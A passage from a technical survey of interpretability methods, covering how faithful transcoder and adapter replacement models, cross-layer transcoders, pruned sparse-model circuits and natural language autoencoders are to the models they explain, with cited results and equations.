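Mazur and colleagues traced the input to one feature at a time in FLUX.1, and the share that came from earlier features depended on the type of feature. For features that respond to parts of the image, earlier features accounted for 46% of the input in the final graphs, and error nodes accounted for 30%, including errors from cutting the graph short. For features that respond to the text prompt, earlier features accounted for 84%.

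Sometimes the replacement model relies almost entirely on error terms. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, which have no inputs, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal.

Frozen attention can hide just as much. When a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The reason is presumably that it also followed "Aunt". The model used that information when computing its attention pattern, which the local model copies from the original run.

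The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has the same problem. It connects the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but it doesn't show how the model recognised that 1945, the date beside that label, was correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

The researchers tested the local model away from the original prompt's activations by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers suspect that the fixed divisors are one reason the effects differ in size. They froze attention in the original model for this test, so the comparison doesn't cover changes in where the model attends.

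Frozen attention makes some other confirmations of the graph nearly automatic. If the graph has a direct connection from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always reduce B's activation, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues from B to a third feature and to the output, as the graph predicts.

### Subtracting the shared weights

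One can measure how much the shared parts contribute by running the replacement model without the explainer. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They wanted to explain what changed in the MLPs when DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, on 800,000 reasoning examples to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the target model.

At each of the 28 layers, they kept the base model's MLP and trained a transcoder, called an adapter, to supply the difference:

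$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x)$

The attention layers, embeddings and normalization came from the target. Setting $T$ to zero gives a hybrid model with the base model's MLPs and the target's other weights. If the hybrid already behaved like the target, the adapters could score well while contributing little.

Hu and colleagues measured top-1 error, which is 100% minus the top-1 agreement with the target, on 5 million tokens generated by the target. They also fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly to estimate how low the error could go when only the MLPs can change. They expected some error to remain because they trained on only 50,000 examples, generated by a different model from the one DeepSeek had used. The last two columns below rescale their results so that the fine-tuned MLPs score 100%.

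| Model | Top-1 error | Score if base is 0% | Score if hybrid is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | 0% | −53.5% |
| Hybrid, no adapter | 28.5% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sparsest adapter | 13.6% | 83.4% | 74.5% |
| Densest adapter | 9.2% | 97.7% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% | 100% | 100% |

From the base model to the densest adapter, the error falls by 30.0 percentage points. The hybrid achieves 10.7 of those points without an adapter, so the shared weights supply about 36% of the gain and the adapter the other 64%. If $s$ is a score measured from the base model and $h$ is the hybrid's own score on that scale, the score measured from the hybrid is

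$s' = \dfrac{s - h}{1 - h}$

The correction barely affects the densest adapter, because its score is already close to the ceiling, but it lowers the sparsest adapter's score by nearly 9 points. An explainer that contributed nothing would score 35% if measured from the base model.

When the ceiling is perfect agreement rather than the fine-tuned MLPs, the densest adapter removes 77% of the base model's error and 68% of the hybrid's. Most of the improvement over the base model still comes from the adapters, so the control supports Hu and colleagues' case.

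The 36% measures what the shared weights achieve when added first, alongside the base model's MLPs. Putting the target's MLPs into the base model first could give a different split, because attention and MLPs interact.

Combining weights from two models might also hurt the hybrid's performance, which would make the adapters look better by comparison. Hu and colleagues therefore retrained the hybrid's normalization weights on a million tokens, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, at 29.9% compared with 29.4%. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the hybrid perform worse.

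The shared weights supply a good part of the agreement on single tokens but little of the reasoning behaviour when the models write whole answers. The hybrid's responses averaged about 1,200 tokens, while the target's ranged from about 4,000 on one mathematics benchmark to 13,000 on a harder one. About 32% of the hybrid's responses broke down into repetition, compared with 3% for the densest adapter. The adapters matched the target's response lengths and typically recovered 50–90% of the gain in accuracy.

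The base model's MLPs also stay in place, and the adapters don't explain them. This is partly why the adapters are so sparse. They average 0.1 to 10 active features per token and layer, while explainers that reconstruct everything typically need 20 to 200. A low error here is evidence about what fine-tuning changed, not about how the MLPs work as a whole.

### Do later layers compensate?

A replacement model with many substitutes can also get the right output through errors that cancel. Suppose the adapter at layer 5 writes 2 units too much in some direction and the adapter at layer 20 removes them. The full replacement model would work well, although neither adapter imitates the layer it replaces. Replacing only the first ten layers would expose the problem, since the target's layer 20 wouldn't remove the extra 2 units.

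Hu and colleagues tested whether adapters rely on later adapters to correct their errors, using adapters with 1.4 active features on average. They replaced the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer, and kept the target's own layers elsewhere. The KL divergence from the target was always lower than with every layer replaced, and it fell steadily as they restored more of the target's layers. If the adapters relied heavily on later ones, some of these mixtures should have done worse than the full replacement. The test could still miss small corrections.

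The adapters did well on these mixtures partly because of how Hu and colleagues trained them. Along with the KL divergence of the full replacement model and the squared error in its activations, they minimised two bridging losses:

$\mathcal{L}_{r \to t} = \sum_{\ell} D_{\text{KL}}\big(y \,\|\, M_{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\big)$

$\mathcal{L}_{t \to r} = \sum_{\ell} D_{\text{KL}}\big(y \,\|\, \hat{M}_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)$

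Here $y$ is the target's output distribution. The activations after layer $\ell$ are $h_\ell$ in the target and $\hat{h}_\ell$ in the replacement model, and $M_{>\ell}$ and $\hat{M}_{>\ell}$ are the remaining layers of each. The first loss is computed by running the replacement model through layer $\ell$ and the target after that, and the second reverses the order. With 28 layers there are $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) ways to mix the two models, and the bridging losses cover only those with a single switch. To save compute, each training step used one randomly chosen layer for the switch.

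Without the bridging losses, activation error stayed very low, but the KL divergence of the mixtures rose substantially, most of all when adapters replaced the last $k$ layers. So a close match at every layer did not ensure that layers from the two models worked well together.

The bridging losses train for replacing the first or last $k$ layers, so success there is weaker evidence. The single-layer test is more independent because it switches from the target to an adapter and back again, which the training didn't directly include.

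None of these mixtures can detect help from the shared weights, since they all use the target's attention. That still requires the hybrid.

### Full replacement in image models

Results from image models show how much a score can depend on which positions and layers researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. CLIP's image encoder splits a picture into patches, each with its own token position. An additional summary position collects information from the patches through attention, and the classification uses only that position's final vector.

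Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers with cross-layer transcoders, either at the summary position alone or at every position. For the smaller sets of patches in the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, this gave the following accuracies:

| Dataset | Original model | Summary position replaced | All positions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.36% | 39.12% |
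| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.90% |

The last column shows that the transcoders are imperfect substitutes, even though they explained about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The middle column shows no sign of this. Replacing only the patch positions did almost exactly as much damage as replacing all positions.

Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the summary position is robust because its reconstruction draws on many layers, so an error in any one layer matters less. The original MLPs at the patch positions could also be identifying what is in the picture, with the original attention layers then moving the result to the summary position. Removing the summary position's MLPs would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stayed high, the transcoders there would have been replacing MLPs that contributed little to it.

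There is some evidence that the source layers contribute, at least in the final layer. When Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the most important source layer from the final layer's reconstruction, accuracy on ImageNet-100 dropped from 80.54% to 74.86%.

Accuracy also depended on how many layers were replaced. On CIFAR-100, replacing the last five layers at every position gave an accuracy of 62.08%, slightly above the original model's, but replacing the last nine reduced it to 54.84%. The five-layer replacement apparently did better because it kept original earlier layers whose computation the transcoders reproduce badly.

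For FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues also tested a full replacement without error terms or frozen attention. They used 32 transcoders, one for the text and one for the image in each of 16 blocks. On the same 512 prompts, the average cosine similarity with the original result fell to 0.78. The pictures kept their overall composition and object placement, but fine details changed.

"Full" needs qualifying, because the last 41 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks stayed original. Those blocks may have corrected some of the errors from the replacement, or produced a plausible picture from poor inputs. To judge the similarity of 0.78, one would also need the similarity after replacing the same 32 MLPs with their average outputs.

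### Controls to ask for

To compare replacement scores, a reader needs to know whether each tested model had error terms or frozen attention. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts for later conversations. In the smallest model, they detected no circuit for extracting facts or using them in answers. To rule out poor transcoders as the reason, they report that the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts.

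The 98.7% agreement that Mao and colleagues report is far above the 50% in *Circuit Tracing*. Their prompts may have been easier, since they end partway through a fixed format that leaves few plausible next words. But Mao and colleagues trace their circuits in a local replacement model with error terms and frozen attention, and they don't say whether they also used these in the agreement test. If they did, almost any transcoder would have passed, so the 98.7% couldn't rule out a poor one.

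For any score that depends on the explainer, the most useful control is the same replacement model without the explainer. For a transcoder, this means mean-ablating the MLPs it replaces, and for an adapter, it means using the hybrid. The same idea applies to natural language autoencoders whose reconstructors start as copies of the target model.

Results are also more useful when every position and every intended layer is replaced at once, because a splice at one position or in a few late layers leaves much of the original model in place. If there are several substitutes, mixing them with the original's layers can help show whether the substitutes depend on one another's errors. If the replacement model uses error terms, the share of influence that starts at those terms is more informative than how closely the model's output matches the original's.

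Agreement on the original model's mistakes is worth reporting separately. A replacement model can often reach a correct answer in many ways, including through the parts it shares with the original, but it is less likely to reproduce a particular wrong answer by accident. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests circuits that keep part of a model and replace the rest with constants, fitted to keep the KL divergence from the full model low. This fitting didn't ensure that the circuits made the same errors as the full model. When completing a sentence with the right name was the task, one circuit initially reproduced only 14.2% of the full model's exact errors. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and token position raised this to 75.1%.

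Some mistakes may themselves come from the shared attention layers. Agreement on errors therefore needs the same control as any other score.

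## Same outputs from a different mechanism

A replacement model could pass all of these controls, and even repeat the target model's mistakes, without being mechanistically faithful, because it might compute its answers through different steps than the target model does.

The list 4, 3, 2, 1 illustrates Olah's comparison with sorting algorithms. Insertion sort inserts each number in turn among those already sorted, so partway through, the list reads 2, 3, 4, 1. Merge sort orders neighbouring pairs and then combines them, so partway through, it reads 3, 4, 1, 2. Both end with 1, 2, 3, 4. But if someone changes the 4 to a 0 at that point, insertion sort ends with 2, 3, 0, 1 and merge sort with 1, 2, 3, 0, so anyone who mistook one algorithm for the other would predict the wrong result.

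Olah thinks this problem is much more serious for transcoders than for SAEs, because transcoders replace a computation. They have some protection, since each one has to match the original output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Even so, Olah found a simple case in which a transcoder for a single layer learns the wrong mechanism.

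### A transcoder that memorises

The layer in Olah's toy model computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which takes two ReLU neurons per entry:

$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$

In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a sparsity penalty learned the original neurons almost exactly, so it was mechanistically faithful.

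Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature stays off unless the first three entries add up to more than 2. At $p$ they add up to 3, so the feature adds $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$ to the output, which is the right answer. But the original layer treats every entry separately and has nothing that responds to $p$ as a whole. The transcoder has memorised something that the layer it imitates did not.

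The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$, because the memorised solution needs only one active feature there and the faithful solution needs three. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, memorising it lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.1 without reducing accuracy. Olah found that whether such a feature formed depended on the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

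Language models memorise some passages, and a transcoder feature for a passage the model has memorised would be faithful. But training text repeats many passages, such as software licences, so training can lead a transcoder to memorise them whether or not the model did. A good reconstruction score doesn't show whether the model memorised them too.

### Jacobian matching

Small changes to the input can distinguish the two mechanisms. If the first entry of $p$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the first three entries of the correct output are 0.9, 1 and 1. With the values above, the memorised feature gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because it responds only to the sum.

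The Jacobian is a matrix that collects all of these responses. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For the first three entries at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_{\text{T}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between them to the training objective:

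$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}}\|_F^2$

Here it equals 6, although the two outputs at $p$ are identical. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would be very expensive, so Olah uses an equivalent average over random vectors $v$, with a constant $K$ that depends on how one draws them:

$K\, \mathbb{E}_v \|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{T}}v\|^2$

Each term compares how the two layers respond to a small push in one random direction, which takes little compute.

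Olah looks at Jacobians because a ReLU layer's Jacobian is built from its weights. Each active neuron contributes the product of its output and input weights, and the Jacobian is the sum of these contributions. Differences that don't affect the computation, such as the order of the neurons, don't change the Jacobian.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted the ordinary features for the first three entries. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and describes a way to get around the penalty on feature activity. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty that grows with activity, but it still has a large effect on the Jacobian. A penalty that comes closer to counting active features reduces the advantage of such a feature.

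It's also unclear how closely the Jacobians should match. Suppose an MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for the feature and nine weak ones that are only side effects of sharing neurons. A good explanation should leave out the weak responses, so even an ideal transcoder wouldn't match the MLP's Jacobian perfectly.

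Jacobian matching is also less informative about computations that take several steps, because the Jacobian of two consecutive layers is the product of their separate Jacobians, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product.

### Jacobians of real transcoders

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and of the MLP they imitate, in Anthropic's 18-layer model. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders got larger. The design partly limits the match, because each active feature can respond to the input in only one direction. If an MLP responded equally strongly in 2,500 directions, a transcoder with 100 active features could reach a cosine similarity of at most $\sqrt{100/2500} = 0.2$. Real MLPs respond less evenly, so the limit for them is higher. Lindsey and colleagues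 replaced the features with small matrices that each cover many directions, which gave a substantially better match at the same number of active components.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine of about 0.3 on Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of it came from features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These "neuron features" alone scored as well as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The other features were also less likely to reappear in a second transcoder trained from a different random start.

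A cosine of 0.3 is hard to judge on its own, since nobody knows what a faithful transcoder should score. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the MLP's own most active neurons, with the rest set to zero. In late layers, these neurons matched the full Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did. With a trained linear correction, they also gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders, although their reconstruction error was much higher. So some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without helping reproduce either the model's predictions or its response to small changes.

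The other features can still be useful. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase, while single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a testbed in which the true features are known. The output directions that transcoders learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees, compared with 0.465 for SAEs. Predicting a layer's computation therefore recovered its real parts better than reconstructing its activations did, but still imperfectly.

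### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder can also get the mechanism wrong because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic introduced this design partly to simplify graphs. Several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. *Circuit Tracing* warned that this simplification can hide interactions between features. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph didn't show this at all.

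Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a toy model to find out whether a cross-layer transcoder can also remove a step that does real work. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$

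$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$

If a and b differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if c and d differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$

The researchers set these weights by hand, so they knew the computation takes two steps. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it used no second-layer features, and its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and four more recognised cases where one XOR is false, so the transcoder worked as a lookup table. A graph drawn from it would show the inputs causing the final answer directly, even though the original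 model can only produce the answer through $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data found both steps.

The training objective encourages the shortcut. Once a feature is active, having it write to another layer adds little to the loss, while a new feature in that layer would add to the count of active features. Some versions also penalise the size of a feature's outputs, but the penalty is based on the length of all its output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers then has a total length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer would have a total length of 9.

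The toy model makes shortcuts unusually easy because it has so few inputs. With ten pairs instead of two, such a lookup table would need 1,024 entries just for the true cases. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems may force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps.

### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 small. In their cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the imbalance probably doesn't come from the activations. On dozens of prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers made nearly all the direct contributions to the top prediction in the cross-layer graphs, while all layers contributed about equally in the per-layer graphs. But the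 two Gemma transcoders came from different research groups, so differences in training may account for some of this contrast.

One example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph traces this prediction partly to features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and to none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar change happened with a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and connected the answer mostly to individual words in the text. A reader of the cross-layer graph would conclude that the model just recalls the phrase, while the per-layer graph suggests that it combines memory with general grammar.

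Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could be correct. The suppression experiment makes this less likely, because features that change the model's prediction in a consistent way are probably part of how it makes that prediction. In two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this evidence preliminary.

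One reader of an early write-up suggested that the licence example might only show that this particular transcoder had missed a feature. That is a fair point about a single case, but it doesn't explain the imbalance in GPT-2. Another reader had tried the fix that Lange and colleagues considered most promising, penalising a feature's output to each layer separately. It made little difference to the imbalance between layers in transcoders for Qwen 3. The problem may therefore come less from how the penalty measures length than from the fact that an active feature can be reused.

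### Is it enough to agree on unfamiliar inputs?

The most fundamental objection was about what faithfulness means. One reader wanted to see inputs on which the shortcut and the original give different answers, and cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that this would be a useful test but thought faithfulness requires more. Two programs could use different mechanisms to multiply, one repeated addition and the other the method taught in school, and still give the same correct answer on every input.

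The Boolean example supports Lange's point. A simplified lookup table for the final answer, built by hand, is

$i' = \text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$
$\qquad + \text{ReLU}(b - a + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(b - a - c + d - 3)$

This formula agrees with the two-step version on all 16 inputs. It also agrees on every other input with values between −1 and 1, none of which were in the training data. The two differ only outside that range. For example, at $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$, $c = d = 0$, the original gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. So a test on unfamiliar inputs could cover a wide range and still miss the difference.

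An intervention shows that the two mechanisms differ. On the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the original and the lookup table both give 1. Setting the intermediate value $e$ to zero changes the original's answer to 0, but the lookup table still gives 1 because it doesn't use $e$.

### Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models

Keeping part of the original model and removing the rest can produce the right outputs from the wrong mechanism, just as training a substitute can. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero, leaving as few as 1 in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model much easier to trace.

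To find the circuit for a task, the researchers trained a mask to select the smallest set of nodes (neurons or similarly small parts) that still did the task well when every other node was frozen at its average value. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. The circuit that closes a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing just a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for their tasks as well as sufficient.

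This is still a test of outputs. The mask is trained to keep the task loss low, and that objective doesn't require the remaining nodes to behave as they did in the full model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked easy to interpret, but Drori found four kinds of evidence that the circuits don't show what the full model does.

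Pruning could find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. On the real task, the circuit completes "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the targets to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right, while the real task took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. There is no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

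Circuits could also leave out attention that the model relies on. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends to all words equally. The circuit works anyway because it kept only nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an even average still picks out the name.

Some nodes played different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the circuit. In the circuit, another distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. Anyone who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have described the full model wrongly.

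Finally, circuits could fail on new inputs that the full model handles. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits were wrong almost every time on same-gender sentences.

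### What the pruning results depend on

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zeroing because it gave smaller circuits in his models. With averages, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. This surprised a commenter who had found the opposite pattern in other experiments, though the commenter thought the evidence that nodes change their behaviour was very clear. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* had earlier found a similar dependence on the ablation method in ordinary models, where published circuits scored much worse under a more precise method.

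Normalization explains part of the problem. Removing most nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization step scales it up more than it did in the full model. A few nodes that originally contributed little to the right answer can then produce it alone. When Drori held the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another, so this doesn't fully solve the problem.

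Another commenter proposed a more demanding test, based on work that breaks a model's weights into simpler parts. If a circuit really does the task, it shouldn't matter which of the other nodes are removed. An adversary therefore chooses which of them to remove, rather than removing them all, to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because the removed nodes happen to cancel out would fail. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even faithful circuits.

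Drori criticizes the pruning method but doesn't settle whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids pruned circuits and tests single weights instead, partly on Drori's models. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that average ablation is an imperfect measure and that full confidence would need something like causal scrubbing.

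### When the mechanism matters

The mechanism matters more when people use an explanation to predict what a model will do on new inputs than when they only want a substitute that predicts text like the text it was tested on, where it doesn't matter at all. Someone relying on Drori's circuits would have expected the model to fail almost completely on sentences that it usually gets right. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits did much better. It counts how deeply lists of brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the prediction came from the proposed mechanism and nobody had trained the circuit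 to match the model's errors on long lists.

The mechanism matters most when someone wants to change the model. To remove a behaviour or correct a fact, they need to know which internal steps the answer depends on, and they will get this wrong if they rely on a substitute that skips a step. In the licence example, suppressing a general feature for verbs changed the next word, although the cross-layer graph gave no reason to expect this. Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Findings from the replacement model remain hypotheses about the original until researchers test them by intervening on the original.

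## Explanations in words and reconstructors copied from the model

A splice with an SAE or a transcoder tests the numerical code but not the labels, because the decoder doesn't use them. To test an explanation in words, researchers have to rebuild the activation from the words. They first tried this with labels for single neurons and SAE entries, but the labels contained far too little information to rebuild the activation. NLAs do much better with a few paragraphs of text. But the language model that turns this text back into an activation starts as a copy of the target model, so some of the score may come from the copy instead of the explanation.

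### Rebuilding a code from its labels

In 2023, Bills and colleagues spliced predicted values into GPT-2 XL, replacing only one of its 307,200 neurons at a time. A splice this small does little damage even if the predictions are bad. Good predictions can also come from a wrong explanation. Šekrst and Geld note that an explanation may describe something that merely tends to accompany whatever the neuron responds to, and such an explanation can fail on new text.

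EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to do the same for a whole layer. It used an SAE at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE had about 131,000 entries, each with a written explanation, and about 50 were active at a time. A language model was to read a passage and the explanations, then predict which entries were active and how strongly. The SAE's decoder would turn these predictions into an activation. In preliminary tests, replacing the whole encoder this way destroyed almost all of Gemma's performance.

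To find out how far the explanations fell short, EleutherAI first measured how complete the code has to be. On 100 sequences of 64 tokens, it spliced in reconstructions built from only some of the active entries. Using the strongest 20% gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as using all of them. Selecting entries at random took most of them to do as well. Missing a weak entry therefore has little effect, while missing a strong one can be very damaging.

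EleutherAI then gave Llama 3.1 models 32-token passages and asked which entries were active on the last token. The explanations were based either on text where an entry was most active or on text from across its whole range of activity.

| Model and information given | Active entries found |
|---|---|
| 8B, explanations from the most active text | 34% |
| 8B, explanations from the whole range | 42% |
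| 70B, explanations from the whole range | 44% |
| 8B, whole range plus a quality score for each explanation | 57–58% |

The KL divergence could exceed 10 nats when the predictions missed some of the strongest entries, even if they included more than half of the active ones. EleutherAI also made the test much easier by using the true strength of each active entry that the model found and ignoring any inactive entries that it wrongly marked as active. The original model's activations thus supplied what the explanations couldn't, much as error terms do in a local replacement model.

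Without this help, false positives would far outnumber the active entries in the code. Llama correctly classified about 90% of inactive entries, but the other 10% come to about 13,000 entries, compared with about 50 that are really active. EleutherAI counted every entry that Llama rated more likely active than not and got about 9,000, including 40% of the active ones. Only about one in 450 of these entries was really active. Llama's predictions of strength, on a scale from 0 to 9, had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.21 with the true values.

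These results show that the labels cannot replace the encoder, but the labels may still be true. A current language model would probably use the labels better than Llama 3.1 did, although going from the 8B model to the 70B model added only two percentage points.

### How an NLA learns

NLAs avoid the problem of incomplete labels by training the verbalizer to write explanations that contain enough information to reconstruct the activation. The verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the target model, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of only the layers up to the one whose activations the NLA explains. In most of the Claude NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, that layer is about two thirds of the way through the network. The reconstructor processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt, then applies a learned linear map with an added constant to its activation at the last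 token to produce the reconstruction.

A plain copy of the target has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start on examples:

1. Cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token of each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read each text and describe the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next.
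3. Train the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
4. Take new activations and let the verbalizer write several explanations of each.
5. Run the explanations through the reconstructor and measure the squared distance between each result and the original activation.
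6. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce this distance.
7. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that explanations with better reconstructions than others of the same activation become more likely.

Training repeats steps 4 to 7 until the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words. Adjusting its weights slightly changes the probability of each word, but the reconstruction error gives no direct gradient for swapping one word for another.

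Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE. For Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for the smaller Qwen3-8B in 500 rounds, each using 256 activations with eight explanations per activation, or about a million explanations in total.

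Nothing in the reconstruction error requires readable text. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a KL penalty keeps it near that style during reinforcement learning. With $V$ for the verbalizer, $V_0$ for the verbalizer after the warm start, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for an explanation of activation $h$, the verbalizer's objective is roughly

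$\max_V \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\|h - R(z)\|^2\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_0)$

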